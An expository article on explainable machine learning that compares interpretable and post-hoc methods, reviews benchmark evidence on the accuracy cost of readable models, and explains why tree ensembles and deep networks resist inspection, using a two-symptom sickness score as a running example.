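# Why Accurate Models Are Hard to Inspect, and How to Choose Among Methods That Explain Them

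## Models, predictions and the kinds of explanation

Explainable machine learning is the study of how people can understand the outputs of models that computers fit to data. People need it when they have to act on a prediction or answer for it, as a doctor does with a risk score. Developers can train a model simple enough to read, or they can train whichever model predicts best and then apply a separate method to explain its predictions. Researchers have developed many of these separate methods, and two of them often explain the same prediction differently.

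A prediction model is a function that takes facts about a case and returns an estimate of something else about it. These facts, such as a house's floor area and age or a patient's symptoms and blood pressure, are called features. The output may be a number, such as a price, or a class, such as "spam" or "not spam". Friedman (2001) gives the usual formal version in *Greedy Function Approximation*. It has features x = (x₁, …, xₙ), an output y, a training sample of cases with known values of both, and a loss function L(y, F(x)) that measures how bad it is to predict F(x) when the truth is y. Squared error, (y − F(x))², is a common choice. Training searches for the function F with the smallest expected loss.

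The training objective does not reward a function for being easy to follow. Lipton (2016) argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that people want an interpretation when the objective leaves out something they care about, such as whether a hiring decision is legal.

### Six kinds of model

A **linear model** multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results: f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. A weight of 3 means that one more unit of the feature adds 3 to the prediction, for every case. Few models look easier to read, but a feature's weight can change depending on which other features the model includes. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes features for old age, infancy or a weak immune system.

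A **decision tree** applies a series of tests to single features ("is diastolic blood pressure over 150?") until the case reaches an end point, called a leaf, which holds a stored output. The leaves divide the space of possible inputs into non-overlapping regions R₁, R₂ and so on, and the tree returns the constant bⱼ for any input x in Rⱼ. To follow one prediction, a person needs only the path from the first test to the leaf, which can be fairly short even when the whole tree is very large.

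An **additive model** replaces each weight with a function, so that f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ). Each function can take whatever shape fits the data; predicted income, for example, might rise steeply between the ages of 20 and 50 and then level off. *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) describes each function as a lookup table. To make a prediction, one looks up the contribution of each feature, such as the person's age, in its table and adds the contributions together. For some tasks, a fixed transformation then turns the sum into, say, a probability. Some additive models also include functions of two features, fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ), to capture interactions, which are joint effects that differ from the sum of the features' separate effects.

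A **random forest** is an ensemble, a model that combines the outputs of many simpler ones. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, grew each tree on a fresh random draw from the training cases and let it choose, at each split, from only a small random group of features. For classification, the forest returns the class that the most trees predict, and for numerical outputs it returns their average. The randomness is meant to make the trees err on different cases. Breiman proved that the forest's error rate is at most ρ(1 − s²)/s², where s is the strength of the trees (roughly, how far the vote for the right class exceeds the vote for the most popular wrong one) and ρ is the average correlation between them. Breiman conceded that the bound is loose, but it explains why the trees are randomized, since halving the correlation at a given strength halves the bound.

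**Gradient boosting** also combines trees, but grows them in sequence, each one correcting the sum of those before it. With squared error, the model starts by predicting the average output for every case. The algorithm then computes the residuals, the gaps between the true values and the current predictions, fits a small tree to them, adds that tree's output to the model, and repeats. Suppose the average house sells for 300 and a particular one sells for 380, a residual of 80. If the first tree puts that house in a leaf with an average residual of 50, the prediction rises to 350, leaving a residual of 30 for later trees to reduce. For other loss functions, the trees fit the negative gradient of the loss instead of the residual, which gives the method its name. The final prediction is a sum of one leaf score from every tree. *XGBoost* (Chen and Guestrin, 2016) presented a fast implementation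 that soon became a default choice in data-science competitions.

A **deep network** passes the features through many layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by learned weights, sums the products, applies a non-linear function and sends the results to the next layer. In *Deep Learning*, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton describe the results as representations of the data at multiple levels of abstraction. Training relies on backpropagation, an algorithm that works backwards from the error at the output to find how each weight should change. According to *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on interpretable machine learning, a single prediction can involve millions of multiplications, too many for any human to follow.

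### The tension as Lundberg and Lee put it

Lundberg and Lee (2017) wrote in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that the highest accuracy on large modern datasets often comes from ensembles and deep networks that "even experts struggle to interpret". Researchers had developed various methods for explaining predictions, but it was often unclear how the methods were related and when to prefer one over another.

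Either of the two complaints here could be true without the other. The first is that more accurate models seem to be harder to read. This is an empirical claim, qualified by "often" and "large", and it could fail on a given dataset. The second is about the explanation methods, and it would still apply even if only a few applications needed a complex model.

The meaning of "interpretable" was also less settled than the statement suggests. In 2001 Breiman called a forest "impenetrable as far as simple interpretations of its mechanism go". In the same year Friedman described boosted trees, which also sum over many trees, as "interpretable". They probably disagreed less than these quotations suggest, since Friedman's article included tools for interpreting the boosted model, and Breiman too went on to offer a way of measuring which variables mattered. Whether such a model counts as interpretable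 depends on whether one has to read the model itself or may use tools like these.

### A score with two symptoms

Lundberg and Lee's article also includes a model simple enough to understand in full. It uses two features, fever and cough, to give a patient a sickness score.

| Fever | Cough | Score |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0 |
| yes | no | 5 |
| no | yes | 5 |
| yes | yes | 2 |

The rule makes little medical sense, which is an advantage because readers can't use what they know about fevers to guess how the model treats them. A tree with four leaves reproduces the table exactly, but an additive model without pairs cannot, because getting the first three rows right requires it to give each symptom 5 points and so predict 10 for a patient with both. If F and C stand for fever and cough (1 if present, 0 if absent), the full formula is 5F + 5C − 8FC, and the −8 is the interaction. The prediction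 to explain is the 2 in the last row.

### Reading the model or explaining it afterwards

For a model like this one, Lundberg and Lee hold that the best explanation is the model itself. This is the idea behind an interpretable model, whose structure a person can read to follow its predictions. Lipton distinguished two senses in which a model might be interpretable. A model is simulatable if a person could take the inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. It is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning on its own. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) classes trees mainly as simulatable, and linear and additive models as decomposable.

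Even linear models and decision trees can be too large to understand easily. Lipton pointed out that a linear model with thousands of features, or a very deep tree, may be harder to understand than a compact neural network, so a model's type is a weaker guide to its interpretability than people tend to assume.

A post-hoc explanation, by contrast, is an account of the model's behaviour that a separate method produces after training. Some of these methods are model-specific. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influenced the output, need a model with gradients, as *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) notes. Other methods are model-agnostic and work by changing the inputs and recording the outputs, without using the model's internals.

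The boundary between the two approaches is blurry, and *Methods Overview* warns against taking the categories too seriously. It gives the example of a boosted ensemble in which every tree has only one split. Each tree then depends on a single feature, so the ensemble is an additive model.

Billa and colleagues maintain that an interpretable model guarantees an exact account of its own logic, whereas a post-hoc method only approximates it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that someone has to verify. Their example is attention, a component of language-processing networks that assigns weights to the words of a text. Many researchers took those weights for a built-in explanation until later experiments cast doubt on that view. The two positions are compatible, at least for small models. The path through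 a short decision tree is the computation that produced the output, and one can check this by hand. Attention weights are only one part of a network's computation, so they do not show what the rest of the network did.

### One prediction or the whole model

Explanations also differ in scope. A global explanation describes how a model behaves across a dataset, and a local one accounts for a single prediction. The weights of a linear model serve as both because they apply to every case. Lundberg and Lee (2016) argued in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* that complex models are easier to explain locally, because a relationship that can't be summarized briefly across all cases may have a short summary for a particular case.

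Breiman gave an early example of a global explanation. A random forest predicted the party of 435 members of the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues. Breiman shuffled the values of one vote at a time among the members and measured how much the forest's error grew. Shuffling the fourth vote tripled the error, and a forest that used only that vote did about as well as one that used all 16. This shows which vote mattered most to the forest overall, but it doesn't explain why the forest assigned a particular member to a party, which might have depended on other votes.

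### Attributions and other forms

Most of the methods that Lundberg and Lee wanted to relate produce feature attributions, which give each feature a number for its part in one prediction. For the sickness score, an attribution would be one number for fever and one for cough. SHAP, the method they proposed, also produces feature attributions and is based on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit.

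Other kinds of explanation can account for the same 2. A counterfactual explanation states what change in the input would change the output. Here, the patient would have scored 5 without the cough. A rule states conditions that guarantee the output regardless of the other features. In this case it would have to name both symptoms, because neither alone guarantees a 2. An explanation by example points to cases, such as an earlier patient with the same symptoms or the training cases that most influenced the prediction. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) divides post-hoc methods mainly by whether they explain with features or examples.

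Some of these forms are easier to check than others. Anyone can test the counterfactual by running the model again without the cough. But no single run can confirm fever's share of the 2, because that share depends on a rule for dividing credit that is not part of the model. *Methods Overview* similarly describes attributions as a kind of model on top of the model, and for that reason doubts that they suit high-stakes justification.

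### Faithful and plausible

An explanation can convince people and still be wrong about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the process that produced the prediction. They imagine a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge believes describes the model's reasoning. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

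They also list Lundberg and Lee's 2017 article among works that do not clearly separate the two. This criticism has some basis. To test their method, Lundberg and Lee asked people recruited online to divide the credit for the sickness score between the symptoms, assuming that a good explanation should agree with those of humans who understand the model. The model was small enough for participants to understand fully, so the assumption is less risky than it would be for a deep network, but such a study still measures how people divide credit.

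Measuring faithfulness directly is harder. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024), which covers the explanations that language models give of their own answers, reported that researchers had no agreed metric for faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats measuring it as an open problem. Nobody can observe a language model's decision process directly, so researchers use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can give different results.

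The table contains the whole sickness score model, but it is still hard to say whether the fever raised or lowered the score of the patient who scored 2. A patient with only a fever scores 5 points more than a patient with no symptoms, but a patient with both a fever and a cough scores 3 points less than a patient with only a cough.

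## Whether accurate models have to be complex

If readable models always predicted as well as complex ones, there would be little reason to use a complex model and then explain it. Much of the literature on explanation methods assumes that readable models are sometimes less accurate. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) includes a chart that shows interpretability falling as performance rises, but it presents the chart as tentative and warns that more complex models are not necessarily more accurate. Several groups have since measured the difference in accuracy between readable and complex models, mostly on tabular data, where each row is a case and each column is a feature with its own meaning.

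### A benchmark of 51 datasets

TabArena is a public leaderboard for models of tabular data. To set it up, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51. The datasets they dropped included duplicates, tables extracted from images or text, data generated from a formula, and datasets with fewer than 500 training cases. They ran 16 kinds of model and tried 201 settings for most of them. For each kind, they also combined models with different settings into a weighted average, which they describe as tuned and ensembled.

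The strongest interpretable model was the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), the additive model in Nori and colleagues' software. It fits its functions by gradient boosting and can include functions of selected pairs of features. The other models included LightGBM, a fast implementation of gradient boosting, and RealMLP, a neural network designed for tabular data.

| Model | Elo, default settings | Elo, tuned and ensembled | Improvability, tuned and ensembled |
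|---|---|---|---|
| RealMLP | 1246 | 1569 | 6.4% |
| LightGBM | 1206 | 1532 | 8.3% |
| EBM | 1202 | 1292 | 14.4% |
| Random forest | 1000 | 1201 | 14.9% |
| Linear model | 856 | 919 | 30.6% |

Elo ratings, which come from chess, summarize head-to-head results. A model that leads another by d points should win a comparison between them with probability 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). LightGBM leads the EBM by 240 points, so it should win about 80% of their comparisons. RealMLP leads the EBM by 277 points and should win about 83%. But a narrow win counts as much as a large one, so the ratings don't measure how much accuracy a user gives up by choosing the EBM.

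To measure that, Erickson and colleagues introduced improvability. On a single dataset it equals (err − best)/err, the percentage by which switching to the best method would reduce the error, and they average it over all datasets. For tasks with two classes, the error is 1 − AUC. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If the best method on some dataset has an AUC of 0.900, a model with the EBM's average improvability would have an AUC of about 0.883, and one with LightGBM's would have about 0.891. That difference of 0.008 is smaller than most people would guess from hearing that the EBM loses four times out of five, though a lender with millions of applicants may well care about it.

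Other rows of the table don't fit a simple trade-off. The EBM did slightly better than the random forest, an ensemble too large for anyone to read through. With default settings, the EBM and LightGBM were only four Elo points apart, though tuning and ensembling then added 326 points to LightGBM and 90 to the EBM. In improvability, the EBM is almost three quarters of the way from the linear model to LightGBM. On these datasets, then, a linear model seems to lack mostly curved functions of single features, and perhaps of a few pairs, rather than intricate combinations of many features.

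The EBM's rating of 1292 somewhat overstates how well a readable EBM performs, because it comes from a weighted average of many EBMs. The best single setting had a rating of 1236, and even that entry averages eight models fitted to different parts of the training data.

### The leaderboard in late 2026

The 2025 leaders soon lost their place. By September 2026, every method in TabArena's top ten was either a tabular foundation model or an automated ensembling system, according to *TabPFN-3.5* (2026), a report by Prior Labs, which makes one of those models. A tabular foundation model is a large network that developers train in advance on a great many tables, which in TabPFN's case are synthetic. It takes in a new dataset's training cases along with the cases to predict, and returns predictions without further training. Automated ensembling systems such as AutoGluon train many models of different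 kinds and combine them.

The highest-rated version of TabPFN-3.5 had an Elo of 1910 and the best AutoGluon entry had 1786, against 1474 for RealMLP and 1404 for LightGBM. The 506-point gap between TabPFN and LightGBM implies that TabPFN should win about 95% of the time. Elo depends on which other models are included, so LightGBM's 1404 does not mean that it got worse after 2025. Its improvability had roughly doubled, to 16.4%, as expected when the best competing model improves.

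Prior Labs give no figure for the EBM. Unless additive models have improved just as quickly, choosing one now means giving up more accuracy than it did in 2025. The most accurate models are also even further from being readable by a person, since the standard version of TabPFN-3.5 has 220 million parameters and each prediction depends on the training cases as well as the case at hand.

### Studies that found little or no cost

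Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*. They compared seven additive models with seven common machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. After 68,500 runs, including an extensive search over settings, they concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability.

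If a strict trade-off means that a readable model always predicts worse than an unreadable one, a few ties are enough to refute it. TabArena also refutes it, because the tuned and ensembled EBM had the lowest error of all entries on one of the 51 datasets, the same number as RealMLP. TabArena's results do show that readable models tend to predict worse across datasets, but that tendency can have many exceptions. Someone with a single dataset can find out whether it is an exception by fitting both kinds of model.

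Selbæk and Hammer (2026) provide a more direct measurement in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, as a by-product of studying explanations. Averaged over their classification datasets, four complex models (a random forest, gradient boosting, a neural network and a support vector machine) had a mean AUC of 0.917. An additive model fitted directly to the outcomes, with smooth curves and no pairwise terms, reached 0.900, and a linear model reached 0.883. They attribute the remaining gap between the additive model and the complex models to interactions. Because 0.917 is an average over the four complex models, the gap to the best of them on each dataset must be at least as large.

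Billa and colleagues compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. They didn't include any black-box models, so their results don't show how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable model, but they do show where greater flexibility improves accuracy among readable models. On the 137 regression datasets, the EBM ranked first. Symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, was close behind, and the difference was not statistically significant. Linear models ranked near the bottom. On the 79 classification datasets, the EBM had a slight advantage and naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, did poorly, but the other methods overlapped too much to rank reliably. A person who needs a yes-or-no prediction may therefore lose little accuracy by using logistic regression or a small tree, but a plain linear model is a riskier choice for predicting a number.

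### How the choice of test changes the answer

These studies' findings about the models differ less than their conclusions suggest. Much of the difference in conclusions comes from which datasets the researchers used, how much they tuned each model, and how they reported the gap.

Large datasets tend to favour complex models, because it takes many cases to fit an intricate pattern reliably. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, a systematic review, found no consistent winner between the two. The networks tended to do better on datasets that were larger or had more features, though their advantage narrowed over time. One of Selbæk and Hammer's datasets has only 270 rows, which is too few for TabArena. Erickson and colleagues tested models on the features as provided, and they point out that feature engineering, where people construct better inputs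 by hand, could change the ranking. It might help additive models in particular, since a person who suspects an interaction can supply it as a feature.

Tuning can change which model comes out ahead. With the same datasets and software, one could report that an additive model is level with gradient boosting in Elo on default settings, or that it loses 80% of the time with full tuning and ensembling. Comparisons of two interpretable models have also conflicted. An earlier study found that IGANN, an additive model built from neural networks, could outperform the EBM, while Billa and colleagues found that the EBM often did better. They attribute the discrepancy to the earlier study's settings, which did not allow the EBM to use any interactions.

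The choice of metric affects how large a gap appears. Selbæk and Hammer's 0.917 against 0.900 is a difference of 1.7 percentage points, which seems small, but the error, measured as 1 − AUC, falls from 0.100 to 0.083, or by 17%. That is a little more than the EBM's average improvability on TabArena, even though the two studies seem to support opposite conclusions about additive models. Relative error, however, exaggerates small differences when a task is nearly solved. Prior Labs traced most of a gap in improvability between two foundation models to two datasets on which AUC already exceeded 0.997. Going from 0.997 to 0.998 cuts the error by a third.

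On tabular data, readable models are usually less accurate than complex ones. The gap is often small in absolute terms, varies a lot by dataset, and is larger against the best systems of 2026 than against a random forest.

### Why a simple model may be among the good ones

Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) recommends readable models for such decisions and gives a general reason to expect that accurate simple models exist. One of its examples is COMPAS, a proprietary score that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. On records from Florida, a short list of rules about age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS did. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey by Rudin and colleagues, calls it "absolutely magical" that simple and accurate models exist for so many real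 datasets.

The argument relies on the Rashomon set, the set of models that predict about equally well on the same data. Breiman took the name from Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same events. Let f* be the best model in some class and L the loss. The Rashomon set contains every model f in the class with L(f) ≤ (1 + ε)L(f*), where ε is a tolerance such as 5%. Some definitions use L(f*) + ε as the bound instead. Rudin argues that a large Rashomon set is likely to include at least one model that people can interpret.

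Noise in the data tends to make the set larger, as the sickness score shows. If the four combinations of fever and cough are equally common, the additive model with the lowest squared error predicts 2 for a patient with neither symptom, 3 for a patient with one and 4 for a patient with both. It is off by 2 in every row, so its mean squared error is 4. The four-leaf tree has an error of 0, so no tolerance of the form (1 + ε) could bring the additive model into the set.

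Now suppose the recorded scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 10. The tree's expected squared error becomes 100 and the additive model's becomes 104. With a tolerance of 5%, the additive model now belongs to the Rashomon set. The two models would also be hard to tell apart in practice, because it takes about 400 test patients for the gap of 4 to reach twice its standard error.

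Noise has a similar effect in classification. If a fraction ρ of the labels are flipped at random, a model with a true error rate of R has an expected measured error rate of ρ + (1 − 2ρ)R. The expected gap between two models is therefore multiplied by 1 − 2ρ, so with 20% of labels wrong, a gap of five percentage points shrinks to three. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) studied the connection between noise and simplicity in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*. This connection helps explain why simple models do well at predicting outcomes like rearrest or loan default, which depend on many things that no dataset records.

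A large Rashomon set may not contain a simple model. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2022) gives conditions under which it does. The easiest case treats the simple models as random draws from the whole class. If a fraction r of the class is in the Rashomon set, the chance that at least one of k simple models is in it is 1 − (1 − r)^k. With r = 0.001 and k = 5,000, this is more than 99%. But real simple models are not random draws, because they resemble one another and can all miss the same pattern, as every additive model does with the noise-free sickness score. A more realistic condition is that simple models can closely approximate the complex ones, so that a good complex model has a simple neighbour that is nearly as good. Whether this holds depends on the data, and the usual way to find out is to try fitting the simple models.

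Finding the simple model can also take a lot of computing time. Billa and colleagues tested a method that searches for provably optimal small trees. Its trees were smaller than the usual algorithm's and slightly less accurate, and training took around a hundred times as long.

An accurate model that is easy to read can still mislead people about the true pattern. In the noisy version of the sickness score, the additive model is within 5% of the best possible error and anyone can read it. In that model, a fever adds 1 point to every patient's score, but in the true pattern, a fever lowers the score of a patient who also has a cough. A person who reads the additive model learns exactly how it makes predictions but gets the wrong idea of how fever and cough combine. Good predictive accuracy does not rule this out when several different models predict about equally well.

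Given the gap of 0.017 they found, Selbæk and Hammer lean towards keeping the accurate model and explaining it afterwards, contrary to Rudin's recommendation. They grant that the debate also depends on other matters, such as whether people can audit or contest a decision. Their argument requires explanations faithful enough to replace a readable model. Rudin's instead requires a simple model that is accurate enough for the task, and the benchmarks suggest that one is often, but not always, available for tabular data.

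### Images and language

Simple models have more trouble when the raw inputs have no fixed meaning. In a table of patients, the blood pressure column means the same thing in every row, but a pixel in the corner of a photograph might show grass in one picture and an ear in the next. LeCun, Bengio and Hinton illustrate the problem with a Samoyed, a white dog that looks like a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses can differ in almost every pixel, while a Samoyed and a white wolf in the same pose can look nearly identical. A linear model of raw pixels can't group the dogs together and exclude the wolf. Language poses a similar problem, because the effect of "not" depends on the words that follow it.

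The argument about Rashomon sets gives little reason to expect a simple, accurate model for images. People can usually name the animal in a clear photograph easily, so there is little noise to hide the difference between a good model and a bad one. A readable model has to be a network to compete, and researchers have tried to train networks that people can at least partly follow.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2019) applied this approach to images in *This Looks Like That*. Their network compares parts of a photograph with stored parts of training photographs and adds up the similarity scores to choose a class. On a dataset of bird species, it was at most 3.5 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks built on the same base. The final sum is easy to read, but a deep network still computes the similarity scores. Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) showed in *This Looks Like That... Does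 It?* that these scores can differ from human judgements of similarity. Changes that people barely notice, such as those from image compression, could alter which parts the network matched.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make the inner connections of a language model readable. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, they trained transformers, the kind of network behind current language models, with most of the weights forced to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace. They trained the models on Python code and picked simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while leaving it able to do the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than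 those from ordinary models with similar overall performance, and people could follow some of them from input to output.

The trade-off was much worse than any on the tabular leaderboards. At a given network size, sparser weights made predictions worse. A larger network could recover the lost performance, but Gao and colleagues estimated that their sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of equal ability. They also had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond some tens of millions of non-zero weights, and commercial language models have thousands of times as many.

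Later researchers looked for a compromise that takes less compute. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye and colleagues (2025) took ordinary trained models and trained them further to use fewer attention connections, the links through which a transformer moves information between words. They removed more than 99% of these links while keeping the loss at its original level, which makes it much easier to see which words can influence which others. But the network's other layers remain dense, so it is about as hard as before to tell what the model does with the information once it arrives.

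## What makes tree ensembles and deep networks hard to inspect

People who train a boosted ensemble or a deep network can print every split, weight and intermediate value in it, but they struggle to use these to explain why one case got its prediction. This is partly because the model is so large and partly because of how it combines features. Exact questions about the model can also take a computer too long to answer, and a deep network's intermediate values are unlabeled.

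### Size

A gradient-boosted ensemble of 500 trees, each with six levels of splits, has up to 32,000 leaves, since each tree has up to 2⁶ = 64. Each prediction is the sum of 500 leaf scores, and reaching those leaves takes up to 3,000 tests. At five seconds per test, a person could trace one prediction in a little over four hours.

That would confirm the prediction but do little to explain it. The person would have 500 small numbers, each with up to six conditions attached, and the same feature would appear in hundreds of them, with a high score in one tree and a low score in another. Merging the trees into one would not help. Suppose the ensemble's 31,500 splits fall evenly on 20 features, all at different thresholds. They divide each feature's range into 1,576 intervals and the input space into about 10⁶⁴ boxes, each with a constant output. Many neighbouring boxes will have the same output,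 but there are still far too many to list.

A model with many trees can still be readable. A boosted ensemble of one-split trees is an additive model, so 30,000 such trees on 20 features would add up to 20 curves, one per feature. Size makes an ordinary ensemble hard to read mainly because its trees combine several features.

### Interactions

One can write any function of p features as a sum of terms that involve more and more of them:

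f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + … + f₁₂…ₚ(x₁, …, xₚ)

Here f₀ is a constant, each fᵢ is the main effect of one feature, each fᵢⱼ is what a pair of features adds beyond their main effects, and so on up to a term that involves every feature. Each subset of the features has one possible term, so p features give 2ᵖ possible terms. Twenty features give 1,048,576, including 20 main effects, 190 pairs and 1,140 triples.

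The form of a model limits which terms it can have. An additive model without pairwise terms has only the constant and the main effects. In a tree six levels deep, each path tests at most six features, so the ensemble above has no term with more than six. With 20 features, that still allows 60,460 possible terms. A network that mixes all its inputs in the first layer has no such limit.

Most of these terms may be tiny. The EBM's results on TabArena suggest that interactions among three or more features matter little on a typical tabular dataset, though they may still matter a great deal for an individual patient.

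The formula for the sickness score, 5F + 5C − 8FC, is a decomposition of this kind that measures every effect from a patient with no symptoms. We could equally well measure effects from the average patient. If the four combinations of fever and cough are equally common, the average score is 3 and patients with a fever average 3.5, so fever has a main effect of +0.5. Cough has the same main effect, and the pair term for a patient with both symptoms is −2. Both versions give that patient the correct score of 2, as 0 + 5 + 5 − 8 and as 3 + 0.5 + 0.5 − 2. The model is the same, but the main effect of fever is 5 in the first version and 0.5 in the second, because its size depends on where we measure from.

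Feature attributions add a further difficulty because they have no separate place for the pair term. To explain the patient's score of 2 relative to a patient with no symptoms, a method has to divide the −8 between fever and cough. If it splits the −8 evenly, each symptom gets an attribution of 1. The simpler model F + C, which has no interaction, gives the same attributions for this patient. The attributions therefore don't show which model produced them, even though the same patient without the cough would score 1 under the simple model and 5 under the real one.

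One number per feature can't fully describe a tree ensemble or deep network, however accurately those numbers are calculated. A function of 20 yes-or-no features can have a different value for each of over a million combinations, and 20 numbers aren't enough to determine them all. Adding a number for every pair of features brings the total to 210, which captures more of the model's behavior but is correspondingly harder to understand.

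### Computing time

A computer can read models that are too long for a person to read, at least to answer questions with exact answers. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) studied how long this takes for models that sort cases into classes. They count a model as interpretable for a given question if an algorithm can always answer that question in polynomial time, which roughly means that doubling the model's size multiplies the time by no more than a fixed factor.

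Two of their questions are exact versions of the rules and counterfactuals described earlier. A **sufficient reason** is a set of features whose present values guarantee the class, whatever values the other features take. A **minimal change** is the smallest set of features you could alter to change the class. Suppose a clinic refers every patient with a sickness score of 4 or more. The patient with both symptoms scores 2 and gets no referral. The smallest sufficient reason is again the pair of symptoms, and the minimal change is to remove either one.

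In a single tree, finding the minimal change is easy. An algorithm counts how many features would have to change for the case to land in each leaf of a different class, then takes the lowest count. To check a sufficient reason, it fixes the chosen features and looks for a leaf of another class that the case could still reach. If there is none, the reason is sufficient. A tree with 64 leaves needs at most 64 such checks.

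An ensemble decides the class by combining one leaf from each tree, so the algorithm has to look for a combination of leaves that changes the outcome and whose conditions don't contradict each other, as "age over 40" in one tree and "age under 30" in another would. With 500 trees of 64 leaves each, there are 64⁵⁰⁰ combinations, a number with 904 digits. A clever algorithm can skip most of them, but Bassan and colleagues, building partly on proofs by Ordyniak and colleagues, showed that no algorithm can skip enough to finish in polynomial time in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists don't believe.

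| Question about one prediction | One tree | Ensemble of trees |
|---|---|---|
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | fast | hard |
| What is the minimal change? | fast | hard |
| What is the smallest sufficient reason? | hard | harder still |
| With these features fixed, what share of possible cases keeps the class? | fast | harder still |
| What are the Shapley values? | fast | harder still |

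"Harder still" means that the problem would probably stay slow even for someone with a tool that solved the "hard" ones instantly.

The proofs convert logical formulas into tree ensembles. Suppose a formula has 100 clauses, each of the form "A and B and not C", and is true if at least one clause is true. Each clause becomes a small tree that outputs yes exactly when the clause holds, and another 99 trees output yes for every input. A majority of the 199 trees, at least 100, then output yes exactly when the formula is true. For an input that gets a yes, the empty set is a sufficient reason if the ensemble outputs yes for every possible input. Checking this is the same as checking whether the formula is always true, which is a classic hard problem.

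The problem stays hard even when every clause has just three conditions, and a tree for such a clause needs only four leaves. Shrinking the trees therefore doesn't help, because the difficulty comes from combining them. The exception is trees with a single split. An ensemble of those is additive up to the final vote, so an algorithm can find the worst value of each feature separately. Trees become hard for both computers and readers to analyze when they start to combine features.

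Linear models lose their simplicity in even smaller ensembles. A linear classifier outputs yes if a weighted sum of the features reaches a threshold. An algorithm can find its minimal change by altering features in order of their effect on the sum, largest first, until the class changes. With just two such classifiers, the search can be at least as hard as the subset-sum problem, which is to decide whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up to exactly a given target. Suppose the numbers are 3, 5, 8 and 14, the target is 16, and each feature records whether one of the numbers is selected. One classifier outputs yes if the selected numbers total at least 16, and the other if they total at most 16. An ensemble that outputs yes only when both do will output yes only when the total is exactly 16, as it is for 3, 5 and 8. To find out whether any change could turn a no into a yes, an algorithm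 therefore has to solve the subset-sum problem, and no known method is always fast for long lists of numbers with many digits.

This proof depends on weights with many digits, because when the numbers are small, a running list of reachable totals solves the puzzle quickly. The difficulty also arises only because the models vote, since averaging the numerical outputs of two linear models gives another linear model. The smallest sufficient reason is easy to find in one linear classifier, and the proof that finding it is hard in a voting ensemble uses five classifiers.

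A few deep trees are much easier for an algorithm to analyze than many shallow ones. With k trees of m leaves each, there are mᵏ combinations to check. Three trees with 1,000 leaves each have a billion, which a computer can check, whereas 500 trees with four leaves each have about 10³⁰¹. When the number of trees is fixed, every question in the table has a polynomial-time algorithm except finding the smallest sufficient reason, which is hard even for one tree. An algorithm can still find a sufficient reason with no superfluous features, though a smaller one may exist. Bassan and colleagues conclude that fewer, deeper trees are better for someone who needs explanations. Boosting usually builds many shallow trees instead, and because deeper trees let more features interact, this advice suits the algorithm better than the human reader.

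These are all worst-case results, which apply to the hardest ensembles anyone could construct. Training on patient records does not normally produce such ensembles. Researchers have used general-purpose solvers to compute exact explanations for tree ensembles, but these solvers are not guaranteed to be quick every time. Approximation also avoids much of the difficulty. A random sample of 1,000 possible cases estimates the share that keep the same class to within about three percentage points, but it can't rule out a rare exception, as a sufficient reason must. The entry for Shapley values is for explaining the class that the ensemble outputs. To explain the raw sum of leaf scores instead, an algorithm can work tree by tree and add up the results.

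These results also don't measure human understanding. A computer can quickly answer four of the five questions about a single tree with a million leaves, but no one could read that tree. A doctor might get a useful rough idea of an ensemble even if a computer would take years to find its smallest sufficient reasons. The theory adds even less for deep networks, because all five questions are already hard for a single network.

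### Unnamed quantities inside a deep network

Every test in a tree ensemble uses a named feature, such as age. In a deep network, only the inputs and outputs have names. Training shapes the numbers computed in between to improve the network's predictions, and researchers have to work out what, if anything, each number represents.

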